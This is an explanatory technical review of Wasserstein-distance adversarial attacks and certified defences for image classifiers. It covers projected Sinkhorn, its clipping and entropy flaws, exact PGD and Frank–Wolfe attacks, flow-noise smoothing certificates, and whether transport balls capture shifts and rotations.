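Suppose an image has two neighbouring pixels, with 0.8 and 0.2 of the total brightness, and the radius is 0.1. If the gradient step gives w = (0.5, 0.5), the projection returns (0.7, 0.3), since only 0.1 of the brightness can move. If the step raises both pixels by 0.3, to (1.1, 0.5), the projection returns the original (0.8, 0.2), which is the nearest image whose brightness adds up to 1.

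A CIFAR-10 channel has 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions, so Π has 1,024² entries, just over a million. The attack computes a new projection after every gradient step. A standard solver could find each projection exactly, but Wong and colleagues judged that this would take too much computation to repeat hundreds of times.

### The entropy term

Their shortcut builds on *Sinkhorn Distances* (Cuturi, 2013), which introduced a fast way to approximate transport distances. The best plan between two images of n pixels needs at most 2n − 1 non-zero entries, and an exact solver has to work out which ones. In general, the time this takes grows faster than n³. Cuturi added a term that favours high-entropy plans, which spread the brightness over many destinations. The problem then has exactly one solution, in which every entry is the product of a number for its row, a number for its column and a factor that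 shrinks as the transport cost rises. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds this solution by rescaling the rows and columns of a table in turn until both have the right totals.

Wong and colleagues add the same kind of term to the projection:

minimise over z and Π: ½‖w − z‖² + (1/λ) × sum of Π_ij log Π_ij

The three conditions are unchanged, so any solution still lies inside the ball, though it may not be the point closest to w. A larger λ gives entropy less weight. Wong and colleagues set λ to 1,000 for MNIST and 3,000 for CIFAR-10.

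The entropy term can waste the adversary's budget. In the two-pixel image, moving 0.05 from the first pixel to the second and 0.05 back spreads out the plan and uses the whole budget of 0.1, but leaves the image unchanged. Wu and colleagues show that entropy can dominate the projection when w is close to x.

Rough figures for MNIST show why. A step of 0.1 in every pixel shrinks to about 0.001 after rescaling, which makes ½‖w − x‖² about 0.0004. Spreading each pixel's brightness evenly over a window of 25 pixels would lower the entropy term by log(25)/1,000, or about 0.003. The budget may not allow that much spreading, but even a fraction of that reduction can exceed the distance term. Hu and colleagues found that images produced by this attack often used less than half of their budget, which left room for stronger attacks.

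### The dual variables and their updates

Wong and colleagues solve the problem through its dual, which replaces each condition with a price for violating it. There is one price α_i for each row, one price β_j for each column and a single price ψ for transport. The last of these resembles γ in WRM, except that the algorithm adjusts ψ to fit the budget. At the solution, all the entries of the plan follow from these 2n + 1 numbers:

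Π_ij = e^(α_i) × e^(−ψC_ij − 1) × e^(β_j)

The middle factor discourages long moves. At ψ = 2, its value for a one-pixel move is about 14% of its value for staying in place, and for a two-pixel move it is about 2%.

The best prices maximise the dual function, with Π_ij as above:

g(α, β, ψ) = −‖β‖²/(2λ) − ψε + sum of α_i x_i + sum of β_j w_j − sum of Π_ij

The algorithm, projected Sinkhorn, updates one group of prices at a time while holding the others fixed.

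The row update has an exact formula:

α_i = log x_i − log [ sum over j of e^(−ψC_ij − 1) × e^(β_j) ]

The update rescales each row of the plan so that its sum matches the brightness of the corresponding pixel in the original image. If row i adds up to 0.002 and pixel i holds 0.004 of the image's brightness, the update doubles every entry in that row. Cuturi's algorithm has the same step.

The column update is more complicated, because Cuturi's algorithm has a known image as its target, whereas here z is unknown:

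β_j = λw_j − W( λe^(λw_j) × sum over i of e^(α_i − ψC_ij − 1) )

W is the Lambert function, which recovers t from t × e^t. With this value of β_j, column j adds up to w_j − β_j/λ, which is the brightness of the projected pixel. The update thus balances keeping the pixel close to its value after the gradient step against matching the brightness that the plan delivers there.

ψ has no such formula, so the algorithm takes a Newton step, which uses the first and second derivatives of g to estimate where g is largest. The first derivative is the plan's current cost minus the radius ε. If the cost is 0.13 and the radius is 0.1, ψ rises and long moves become rarer. If the cost is below the radius, ψ falls. When a step would make ψ negative, the algorithm halves the step until ψ is at least zero.

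After the prices settle, the algorithm recovers the image from

z_j = w_j − β_j/λ

With λ = 1,000, a pixel with w_j = 0.005 and β_j = 3 ends up at 0.002. The attack multiplies every value by the original total brightness, clips any that exceed white, and takes the next gradient step from there. Clipping removes some brightness and can push the image out of the ball, which later versions of the attack avoid.

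### Local transport plans

Each round of updates includes eight operations whose running time grows with n². To reduce it, Wong and colleagues let brightness move only within a k × k window centred on its original pixel. A 5 × 5 window allows moves of up to two pixels horizontally and vertically, so the longest move, to a corner, is 2.83 pixels.

Each row of the plan then has at most 25 non-zero entries, and the work per round falls from order n² to order nk². For one CIFAR-10 channel, this reduces the number of entries from 1,048,576 to 25,600, a factor of 41. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, the factor is about 2,000. The transport costs within the window are also the same at every pixel, so the algorithm can use software libraries' fast routines for convolutional networks.

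On CIFAR-10, a projection typically needed 30 to 40 rounds of updates, each taking about 0.02 seconds for a batch of 100 images. A 50-step attack on one batch would therefore take 30 to 40 seconds, and attacking all 50,000 training images once would take four to six hours. If the time grew in proportion to the number of entries, the same job without windows would take at least a week.

The window only limits how far the adversary can move pixel intensity, so every image the adversary produces also belongs to the full Wasserstein ball. However, Hu and colleagues point out that a 5 × 5 window cannot represent a shift of the whole picture by more than two pixels.

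### The results of 2019

Wong and colleagues tested their models with a ball that grows during the attack. On MNIST, the radius starts at 0.3 and increases by 10% every ten steps. The attack stops when the model makes a mistake or after 200 steps, at which point the radius has reached about 2. On CIFAR-10, the radius starts at 0.001 and increases by 17% at a time, reaching 0.53 if the attack runs for the maximum of 400 steps. Accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly when the ball reaches that size.

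The standard CIFAR-10 model was a ResNet-18. A radius of 0.01 was enough to make it misclassify 25% of the images. The table compares the models at larger radii.

| Model | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, radius 0.1 | MNIST, clean | MNIST, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.7% | 3% | 98.9% | 4% |
| Standard with binarised images | not reported | not reported | 98.7% | 14% |
| Certified against l_infinity changes | 66% | 61% | 98.2% | 48% |
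| Adversarially trained on this attack | 80.7% | 76% | 97.0% | 86% |

The MNIST accuracies under attack come from the notes published with the code, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The paper reports a 94% success rate for the attack against the standard MNIST model, which would leave 6% accuracy instead of the 4% given in the notes.

Binarisation turns every pixel black or white before classification. It removes small changes in brightness, so researchers often regard it as an easy defence against l_infinity attacks on MNIST. It helped little against this attack because moving brightness between pixels can change a pixel enough to flip it from black to white.

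Robustness to l_infinity changes carried over only partly to pixel-level transport. The certified models had guarantees against l_infinity changes of up to 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, but had not been trained on Wasserstein attacks. On CIFAR-10, the certified model kept about 92% of its correct answers at a radius of 0.1, compared with 94% for the adversarially trained model. The certified model's clean accuracy was low, however, perhaps partly because it was a smaller network. On MNIST, the certified model kept only about half of its correct answers at a radius of 1.0, while the adversarially trained one kept 89%.

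For adversarial training, Wong and colleagues shortened the attack to 50 steps and used the first adversarial example it found for each image. According to Wu and colleagues, the radius grew within a range of 0.1 to 2.1 for MNIST and 0.01 to 0.38 for CIFAR-10. The resulting MNIST model was the only one of the four that the attack could not reduce to 0% accuracy. These figures show resistance to one way of searching the ball, and the later, stronger attacks left both adversarially trained models with much lower accuracy.

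### An obstacle to certificates

Wong and colleagues also asked whether existing certificates for l_infinity balls could cover the Wasserstein ball. Many of these certification methods start with the range of values each pixel can take, then compute the range for every unit, layer by layer, up to the output. If the correct class scores highest throughout the final ranges, no allowed change can cause a misclassification.

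A Wasserstein ball, unlike an l_infinity ball, does not limit each pixel to a narrow range. A white pixel in an average MNIST digit holds only about 1% of the image's brightness, so moving all of it to a neighbouring pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of about 0.01. Even a small ball therefore allows almost any single pixel in or next to the digit to become fully black or fully white. Ranges computed pixel by pixel also include images in which all these pixels change at once, although the Wasserstein distance to such images is far greater than ε. Bounds that have to cover all these images give no useful guarantee. Levine and Feizi later produced the first certified defence with a method that does not rely on such ranges.

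### Ordinary image changes and image content

In the first version of their paper, Wong and colleagues wrote that transport costs "naturally cover" scaling, rotation, translation and distortion. They softened this to "can naturally represent" in the conference version. Both versions of the claim concern small changes, which move brightness only a short distance.

The radius determines how small the changes must be. Shifting a whole image by one pixel has a transport cost of 1 if nothing leaves the frame. The MNIST ball of radius 1.0 can therefore contain a one-pixel shift, but the CIFAR-10 ball of radius 0.1 only allows the image to shift by a tenth of a pixel.

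The ball also contains many images that no camera movement would produce. It is convex, so it contains every blend of any two images in it. If it contains a digit shifted to the left and the same digit shifted to the right, it also contains a double exposure of the two. Wong and colleagues present the ball as one example of a convex region with more structure than an l_p ball, and they do not claim to have described all reasonable adversarial changes.

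Wong and colleagues also claim that the perturbations follow the content of the image. In their example of a handwritten digit, the Wasserstein attack changes the digit and its edges, while an l_infinity attack also changes the empty background. On MNIST, much of this follows from the threat model, because a black background has no brightness to move and a 5 × 5 window lets the digit's brightness move at most two pixels in each direction.

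Wong and colleagues saw the same effect on CIFAR-10, even though photographs have some brightness almost everywhere. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the entropy term, which makes each pixel spread its brightness evenly over its neighbours. In areas of uniform brightness these movements cancel out, but at an edge more brightness leaves the bright side than returns, so the outline of the object appears in the perturbation.

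## Corrected definitions, stronger attacks and certified defences

The models that Wong and colleagues trained against their own attack kept most of their accuracy when tested with it. In 2020 two teams built stronger attacks that move pixel intensity in the same way, and models trained with the old attack failed at much smaller radii. One team, Hu and colleagues, also found two flaws in the original threat model and its algorithm.

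### Brightness and clipping

Wong and colleagues compare rescaled images, so dimming an image has no transport cost in their threat model. Hu and colleagues divided the pixel values of MNIST test images by 30. The adversarially trained model then misclassified 86% of them, although their Wasserstein distance from the originals was zero.

This change dims a white pixel from 255 brightness steps to about 8, which makes the picture look almost black. The old attack could not exploit the gap because it multiplies each projected image by the original brightness, so the gap does not affect the published accuracies. But the threat model as written allowed dimming, and under it the defended model failed at every radius, including zero.

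The old attack's other flaw is that it clips pixels brighter than white. Clipping is harmless for an l_infinity ball, but for a Wasserstein ball it removes brightness, and rescaling then brightens the rest of the image to compensate.

Suppose a row of ten pixels has brightness 1.0 at the first pixel, 0.2 at the second, 0.8 at the last and zero elsewhere. Moving the second pixel's 0.2 onto the first shifts a tenth of the total brightness by one place, for a transport cost of 0.1. The first pixel now holds 1.2, which clipping reduces to 1.0. Clipping also raises the last pixel's share of the total from 40% to 44%, and matching that increase means moving brightness almost the whole length of the row. The distance from the original is now 0.41, about four times its value before clipping.

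The old attack's images often used less than half of the budget, so clipping rarely pushed them outside the ball. When Hu and colleagues tried stronger attacks with the same clipping, the images exceeded the budget by 50% on average and by more than 200% in some cases.

Their corrected ball of radius ε around an image x contains every image x′ that meets three conditions:

- the Wasserstein distance between the rescaled images is at most ε
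- x′ has the same total brightness as x
- every pixel value of x′ lies between 0 and 1

For colour images, the distance is the sum of the distances in the red, green and blue channels, each rescaled separately. Read literally, the brightness condition fixes only the total over all three channels, so an adversary could dim the red channel and brighten the blue one by the same amount without adding to the distance. Applying the condition to each channel prevents this and fits the rule that brightness never moves between channels.

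### Projecting without clipping

To make clipping unnecessary, Hu and colleagues add the pixel limit to the projection itself. On the rescaled image, white corresponds to r = 1/(total brightness), so the new condition is z_j ≤ r for every pixel j. Projected Sinkhorn already works with prices for violating its conditions, and each pixel now gets one more, φ_j, for exceeding white:

φ_j = max(0, λ(w_j − r) − β_j)

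z_j = w_j − (β_j + φ_j)/λ

As before, w is the image after the gradient step, β_j is the column price and λ sets the weight of the entropy term. Suppose λ = 1,000, r = 0.01, w_j = 0.015 and β_j = 2. Without the new price, the pixel would end at 0.013, which is brighter than white. The formula gives φ_j = 3 and brings the pixel down to 0.010. The other prices adjust in the following rounds, and the excess moves to other pixels instead of disappearing.

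The algorithm stops only when the transport cost exceeds ε by at most 1% and the total brightness is off by at most 1%. The extra condition increased the time for an attack on the MNIST test set from 34 minutes with the old projection to 78 with the new one. Starting each projection from the dual variables of the previous step cut this to 38 minutes.

The correction alone makes the attack slightly weaker. The average radius needed to fool an ordinary MNIST model rose from 0.443 to 0.460. With a different gradient step, the radius fell to 0.135.

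### Larger steps and the collapse of a defended model

The old attack changes every pixel by the same small amount, up or down. Hu and colleagues change each pixel in proportion to its gradient, so the most influential pixels change most, and take much larger steps. In one step, a single pixel can change by 6% of the image's total brightness, which is about six times the value of a white pixel in an average MNIST digit. The projection then brings the result back into the ball. Large steps help because the entropy term dominates the projection when the image after the step is close to the original.

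They ran both attacks on the adversarially trained models of Wong and colleagues. The radii in the table are multiplied by the number of pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a scaled radius of 100 corresponds to an ordinary radius of about 0.13.

| Scaled radius | MNIST, old attack | MNIST, new attack | CIFAR-10, old attack | CIFAR-10, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94% | 39% | 82% | 20% |
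| 200 | 91% | 8% | 81% | 9% |
| 500 | 83% | 1% | 80% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 1% | 77% | 0% |

Both changes to the step made the attack stronger. On CIFAR-10 at a scaled radius of 100, larger steps alone lowered accuracy from 82% to 55%, and making them proportional to the gradient, which changed their direction, lowered it further to 20%. On MNIST, larger steps alone lowered accuracy only from 94% to 88%, and most of the drop came from the change in direction.

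Hu and colleagues then trained new models on the stronger attack, raising the radius from 0.1 to 10 during training. At a scaled radius of 100, the new models kept 81% accuracy on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10, compared with 39% and 20% for the older models. Their clean accuracy was 92.8% and 84.4%, and they gained little on ordinary shifts and rotations. Under the old attack, they did worse than the older models at large radii, perhaps because the older models had overfitted to that attack.

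On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls to 43% at a scaled radius of 200 and is still 43% at 1,600, whereas on MNIST it falls from 67% to 1% over the same range. An eightfold increase in the radius should give an adversary many more ways to cause errors, so the attack on CIFAR-10 had probably stalled, and the true robust accuracy is likely to be lower.

### Searching over transport plans

Wu and colleagues traced the weakness of the old attack to its projection. They generated two random 20-by-20 images 0.797 apart and projected one onto balls centred on the other. With a radius of 0.5, an exact projection lands 0.5 from the centre. Projected Sinkhorn returned images between 0.267 and 0.437 from the centre, depending on the weight of the entropy term. With a radius of 1, the image was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but projected Sinkhorn moved it to between 0.356 and 0.555 from the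 centre. An attack that uses this projection loses part of its progress at every step.

Their solution is to search for a transport plan instead of an image. The plan Π determines the altered image, since pixel j receives the sum of column j. The attack therefore becomes:

maximise over Π ≥ 0: loss of the image with pixel values "sum of column j of Π"

subject to:

- row i of Π adds up to x_i, for every pixel i
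- the sum of Π_ij × C_ij over all pairs is at most the budget

There is no longer a condition linking the plan to a separate image. The gradient is also easy to compute. Each entry Π_ij affects the loss only through the brightness it delivers to pixel j, so the gradient of the loss with respect to Π_ij equals its gradient with respect to pixel j.

One version of the attack is PGD on the plan. After a gradient step, the plan G usually breaks both conditions, so the algorithm looks for the nearest plan that meets them. To do this, it only has to find one number, ψ, which sets the penalty on transport. For a given ψ, it subtracts ψ × C_ij from each entry of G and then replaces each row with the closest set of non-negative numbers that adds up to x_i. Each row is a separate small problem with a known exact solution. If the resulting plan's transport cost is over the budget, ψ has to rise, and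 if it is under, ψ can fall. The algorithm finds ψ by bisection, starting from a range that is certain to contain the right value and repeatedly halving it.

The two-pixel image with brightness (0.8, 0.2) and a budget of 0.1 shows how this works. Before the attack, all brightness stays in place, so the rows of the plan are (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.2). Suppose the gradient step adds 0.3 to everything delivered to the second pixel. The rows become (0.8, 0.3) and (0, 0.5). With ψ = 0, the nearest valid plan moves 0.15 from the first pixel to the second, which exceeds the budget. At price ψ, it moves 0.15 − ψ/2, or nothing if that is negative. The starting range is 0 to 2.4, and bisection tries 1.2, 0.6, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.075. The first four prices are too high and the fifth is too low. The search converges to ψ = 0.1, where the plan moves exactly 0.1 and the image becomes (0.7, 0.3). In practice the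 search often ended after 15 halvings, which narrow the range by a factor of about 33,000.

The other version uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which needs no projection. In each round, it approximates the loss as a linear function and finds the plan within the budget that maximises this approximation. It then moves the current plan a fraction of the way towards that one, and the fraction shrinks each round. A weighted average of two valid plans is also valid, so the attack stays within the ball.

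To find the best plan for a linear loss, the attack sets a multiplier on the transport cost and sends each pixel's brightness wherever the gain minus the multiplied cost is highest. At the correct multiplier, there may be a tie. Wu and colleagues give an example with one unit of brightness, a budget of 0.5 and a gain of 2 from moving the unit by one pixel. The correct multiplier is 2, which makes staying and moving equally good. Exactly half of the brightness should move, but the multiplier alone does not determine this, and a rounding error could move all of it and exceed the budget. A small entropy term resolves such ties by splitting the brightness smoothly.

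The table gives the accuracy of ordinary models under attack. It shows two settings of the entropy term for projected Sinkhorn. Settings lower than these caused numerical failures.

| Dataset and radius | Projected Sinkhorn, more entropy | Projected Sinkhorn, less entropy | PGD with exact projection | Frank–Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 78.0% | 58.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 93.0% | 89.9% | 30.3% | 33.5% |
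| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 85.7% | 65.6% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet, 0.005 | 52.4% | 38.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

The ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, but the gaps are far too large to be noise. A radius of 0.005 lets the adversary move half a percent of the brightness by one pixel, which is enough to defeat a CIFAR-10 model almost completely. Wong and colleagues had needed a radius of 0.01 to fool a quarter of the images.

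The comparison also gives the old attack, projected Sinkhorn, an advantage. Wu and colleagues left the pixel limit out of their search, so they repaired the finished plan with a slower projection that enforces both the limit and the budget. The repair weakened their attack, raising accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0.2% to 3.4% at a budget of 0.005. They had no efficient way to repair the images from projected Sinkhorn, so they counted those images unrepaired.

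The exact projection is also faster. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, each round of dual-variable updates took between a fifth and a seventh of the time that projected Sinkhorn needed, and Frank–Wolfe was two to three times faster again, which made it practical for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.005, a model trained with Frank–Wolfe kept 56.8% accuracy against all three attacks, compared with 41.2% for one trained with projected Sinkhorn. On MNIST at 0.5, the figures were 59.7% and 0.6%. Training with the stronger attack therefore produces better defences, but the CIFAR-10 radius is tiny, a twentieth of the one at which Wong and colleagues had reported 76% accuracy.

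### Why certificates needed a different method

Every accuracy reported so far is an upper limit that a better attack could lower. A certificate would rule out a more successful attack, but the methods available in 2019 did not work for pixel-level transport.

Wong and colleagues tried to extend to Wasserstein balls the certificates that Wong and Kolter had developed for l_p balls. Computing these certificates requires the largest value that a linear function of the image can take within the ball, which a simplified form of projected Sinkhorn can find. But it also requires a range of possible values for each pixel, and these ranges are too wide to be useful because even a small Wasserstein ball lets a single pixel turn fully black or white. Wong and colleagues expected a similar problem with l_1 balls, which also let an adversary concentrate the whole budget on a few pixels.

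Randomised smoothing does not need ranges. The developer adds random noise to an image thousands of times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer. An adversary who moves the image a little barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so a large majority cannot turn into a minority. The argument treats the model as a black box, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that it therefore applies to any classifier without modification. In the usual version the noise is Gaussian, and the certificate covers an l_2 ball. *Position* (2025) gives the radius as

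σ/2 × [ Φ⁻¹(share of the top class) − Φ⁻¹(share of the runner-up) ]

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 99% and 1%, the radius is about 0.58.

### Noise on flows between pixels

Levine and Feizi adapted smoothing to pixel-level transport by adding the noise to flows of brightness instead of pixel values. A flow is the net amount that passes between two neighbouring pixels. An MNIST image has 1,512 pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours, so 1,512 numbers describe any rearrangement of its brightness. Longer moves are chains of these flows, so moving 0.1 of the brightness by three pixels adds 0.1 to each of three flows. The total of 0.3 equals the transport cost of the move.

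In a single row of pixels, the flow from pixel i to pixel i + 1 is the total brightness of the first i pixels before the change minus their total brightness after it. For the row of three bright and three dark pixels, a one-pixel shift gives flows of 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 and 0, which add up to a transport cost of 1. Greying by 0.4 gives flows of 0.13, 0.27, 0.40, 0.27 and 0.13, which add up to 1.2. The Wasserstein distance between two rows is the l_1 norm of the flows, so existing certificates for l_1 changes apply.

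In a two-dimensional image, brightness can move between two pixels along several routes, so many sets of flows produce the same change. If the cost of a move is the number of horizontal and vertical steps, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest l_1 norm among these sets. Any image within distance ρ can therefore be reached by flows whose l_1 norm is at most ρ, which is enough for a certificate.

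The smoothed classifier adds independent Laplace noise with standard deviation σ to every flow. (The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and falls off exponentially on both sides.) Shifting Laplace noise by a distance d changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^(√2d/σ). An adversary with budget ρ can therefore divide the top class's share by at most e^(√2ρ/σ) and multiply a rival's share by the same factor. The answer cannot change if

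share of the top class ≥ e^(2√2ρ/σ) × share of the runner-up

Wong and colleagues measure straight-line distance, under which a diagonal move costs 1.41 instead of 2. Allowing for this changes the exponent to 4ρ/σ. If p is a lower bound on the top class's share, and the runner-up might hold all the rest, the certified radius is

ρ = (σ/4) × ln[ p/(1 − p) ]

With σ = 0.01 and p = 99%, the radius is about 0.0115. More noise raises the radius for a given p, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers p.

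The table shows the trade-off. The median certified radius is the largest radius at which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Accuracy without an attack | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.005 | 98.71% | 0.0101 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 97.98% | 0.0132 |
| MNIST | 0.02 | 93.99% | 0.0095 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 83.39% | 0.000179 |
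| CIFAR-10 | 0.0002 | 77.57% | 0.000223 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 68.75% | 0.000209 |

These radii are very small. The best MNIST radius covers moving about one white pixel's worth of brightness to a neighbouring pixel, and the best CIFAR-10 radius covers about a third of that amount across a whole photograph. Shifting an image by one pixel has a transport cost of 1, about 76 times the MNIST radius and 4,500 times the CIFAR-10 radius, so the certificates fall far short of covering even a small camera movement.

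More sampling would make little difference. Levine and Feizi classify 10,000 noisy copies to certify each image. If all the copies receive the same label, p is about 99.97% at 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.02 for σ = 0.01.

Noise on flows still works better than noise on pixels. Ordinary Laplace smoothing also yields a Wasserstein certificate, because moving an amount of brightness changes the l_1 distance by at most twice that amount. But its best median radius on MNIST was 0.0062, less than half that of flow noise. Flow noise preserves more of the picture. In a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, independent pixel noise adds 100 errors to the total brightness. With flow noise, flows between pixels inside the patch leave the total unchanged, so only the 40 flows across its edge affect it.

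Levine and Feizi also attacked their smoothed MNIST model with the method of Wong and colleagues. The smoothed model was more accurate than every other practical defence at small radii, but adversarial training did better at large ones. The median radius the smoothed model withstood was about a hundred times the certified one. Part of that gap must exist because the attack was weak. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues later made an ordinary model misclassify more than two-thirds of images at a radius of 0.001, less than five times the best certified radius.

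The row-of-pixels case applies directly to signals that vary over time. Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, attacked classifiers of heartbeat recordings, where a brief delay moves a peak without changing its shape. The Wasserstein distance in one dimension is a simple sum, so their attack can follow the distance's gradient back into the ball. This worked best when they first clipped the signal to an l_infinity ball. If the clipping limit was too loose, the projection often failed to find a good solution. They also adapted flow smoothing to these signals, which recovered some accuracy but had limited success in many cases.

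### Letting the total brightness change

Fixing the total brightness rules out dimming without a penalty, but it also rules out even slight changes in exposure. Unbalanced transport allows the total to change but penalises the change. Subramanyam uses this version in *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense* because rescaling images to a total of 1 discards information.

In ordinary transport, the rows of the plan must add up exactly to the original image and the columns to the altered one. Subramanyam replaces both requirements with penalties based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in a form that also works when the totals differ:

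sum of a_i × ln(a_i/b_i) − a_i + b_i

If a is a dimmed copy of b, the divergence is about 0.5% of the original brightness when the image is dimmed by a tenth, 15% when its brightness is halved and 85% when it is divided by 30. The divergence is therefore very small for slight changes in exposure and large for the darkening that defeated the model of Wong and colleagues. Its exact size depends on the weight τ of the penalty. A very high τ restores ordinary transport, while a very low τ lets brightness appear and vanish almost anywhere.

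The attack takes a gradient step and then uses Sinkhorn-like updates to find an image that is close to the result and has a low unbalanced cost from the original. It reduced the accuracy of Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model from 81.68% to 0.67%, and that of Hu and colleagues' model from 84.38% to 0%. Hu and colleagues' model is the one whose accuracy had stuck at 43%.

The attack may outperform earlier ones simply because it allows larger changes, so these results do not show that it searches better. Subramanyam notes that the attack's distances are not comparable with those in the earlier papers, because it can change the total brightness and move brightness anywhere in the image instead of only within a 5-by-5 window. On MNIST, the attack left the ordinary model with slightly more accuracy (1.7%) than the defended model of Wong and colleagues (0%).

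An MNIST model trained on this attack had 85.65% accuracy under AutoAttack in the l_2 norm, while both earlier Wasserstein-trained models scored below 0.1%. This is probably because unbalanced transport, like an l_p attack, can brighten one pixel without darkening another. If so, the model's l_p robustness comes from the part of the threat model that least resembles transport.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

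Searches of recent preprints found no certificates from 2025 or 2026 and no attacks from those years whose pixel-transport budget depends on distance, although they may have missed some. The closest attack is Partial Sinkhorn, by Bertolace and colleagues, but its exact version ignores how far brightness moves. The algorithm in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) instead searches for the image with the largest Wasserstein distance from the original. It starts from a black image and sets one pixel at a time.

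Recent work on Wasserstein robustness mostly moves whole examples, as in the attack by Le and colleagues and the training methods in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*. Newer papers on smoothing describe Gaussian noise on pixel values. For pixel-level transport, the largest median certified radii found are still those Levine and Feizi published in 2019.

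## Do pixel-transport attacks resemble ordinary image changes?

Wong and colleagues proposed pixel-level transport partly because it represents shifts, rotations and distortions more naturally than an l_p norm does. If they are right, a fairly small Wasserstein ball should contain such changes, and a model trained on perturbations from that ball should handle them better. Hu and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distances these changes produce and tested a trained model. The distances partly support the idea, but the model handled the changes only a little better, and a ball large enough to contain even a one-pixel shift also contains far more harmful changes.

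### The distance of a shift, a rotation and a blur

Hu and colleagues shifted, rotated and blurred the test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 by fixed amounts and averaged the distances from the originals. They measured shifts as a percentage of the image's width, so 5% is 1.4 pixels on MNIST and 1.6 on CIFAR-10. Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours inside a window, and the table gives the window's width in pixels.

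| Change | MNIST, l_2 | MNIST, transport | CIFAR-10, l_2 | CIFAR-10, transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift, 5% | 5.2 | 1.0 | 41.0 | 1.0 |
| Shift, 10% | 8.1 | 2.2 | 61.6 | 2.0 |
| Shift, 20% | 10.3 | 4.2 | 82.6 | 3.7 |
| Rotation, 5° | 3.7 | 0.5 | 38.4 | 0.8 |
| Rotation, 10° | 5.4 | 0.8 | 54.8 | 1.6 |
| Rotation, 20° | 7.8 | 1.5 | 71.4 | 2.8 |
| Blur, width 3 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 14.8 | 0.8 |
| Blur, width 5 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 25.4 | 1.6 |
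| Blur, width 7 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 31.3 | 2.2 |

The transport and l_2 distances are in different units, so only their growth can be compared. When the shift grows fourfold, the transport distance grows about fourfold and the l_2 distance only doubles. Rotation follows a similar pattern, with transport distances growing by a factor of 3.0 on MNIST and 3.5 on CIFAR-10. Blur on MNIST fits less well, because a window of width 7 reaches three times as far from its centre as one of width 3, but the transport distance is about five times as large.

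The l_2 distance levels off because it ignores how far the content has moved. An average MNIST digit has an l_2 length of about 9.2. Two such digits that share no bright pixels are 9.2 × √2 ≈ 13 apart, whether they sit side by side or in opposite corners. A 20% shift already produces most of that distance. Transport cost keeps rising as the digit moves away, so it measures the size of a shift better.

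### What else fits in a ball that contains a shift

A threat model's radius also needs to be small enough to exclude changes that nobody expects a model to withstand. Wong et al. and Wu et al. both measure the radius in units where shifting the whole image by one pixel has a transport cost of 1, if nothing leaves the frame. The exact attack by Wu et al. reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 3.4% at a radius of 0.005, which is 1/200 of the cost of that shift.

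Hu and colleagues use different conventions. Their accuracy tables multiply the radius by the number of pixels, whereas the distances above are unscaled. For colour images, they define the distance as the sum of the red, green and blue distances, so a one-pixel shift would have a distance of 3. They do not specify whether the CIFAR-10 distances above are sums or averages. If the distances are sums, the 5% shift has a distance of about 0.33 in Wu and colleagues' unit, which is 67 times the attack radius.

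The transport cost of a shift also depends on what happens at the edge of the frame. If an evenly bright photograph loses a column on one side and gains a black one on the other, the average position of the brightness moves by only half a pixel, and the cost is 0.5. On any of these readings, the shift lies far outside the ball in which the attack almost always succeeds.

MNIST images have a single channel, so colour doesn't complicate the comparison. The attack of Hu and colleagues reduced their own defended model to 14% accuracy at a radius of 1.02. The same model classified 91.2% of images correctly after a 5% shift, which had an average distance of 1.0. A model can therefore handle shifts well and still fail on most images under other perturbations in a ball of about the same size.

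Some images in the Wasserstein ball may no longer match their original label. At a radius of 1, an adversary can move a tenth of a digit's brightness by ten pixels. This is equivalent to moving about ten white pixels, which might be enough to detach part of a stroke and close a gap elsewhere. The usual attacks only move brightness within 5-by-5 windows, which rules out such long moves, but the full ball allows them. If the ball contains both a 3 and a convincing 8 made from it, no model can be accurate throughout the ball.

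An l_2 ball has the same problem, probably in a milder form. An l_2 radius of 0.5 was enough to reduce the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues to 0.2% accuracy. Hu and colleagues report an l_2 distance of 41.0 for a 5% shift, but their pixel values cannot run from 0 to 1, because an all-black and an all-white CIFAR-10 image would then be only 55.4 apart, less than several of their distances. Researchers commonly standardise these images by dividing pixel values by about 0.25. If Hu and colleagues did so, the shift is about 10 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 20 times the attack's radius. A small shift therefore seems to be further away in transport distance than in l_2, relative to the distance an attacker needs.

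### Exact attacks move only a few pixels

The perturbations of Wong and colleagues looked fairly natural because they followed the outlines in the image. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the entropy term, and tested the explanation by varying the term in their own Frank–Wolfe attack. At a weight of 0.001, the perturbations were very sparse and did not follow the image, and exact PGD gave similar results. Outlines began to appear as the weight increased, and at a weight of 10 the perturbations resembled those of Wong and colleagues. A heavy entropy term also weakens the attack, so the natural look is partly a sign of poor optimisation.

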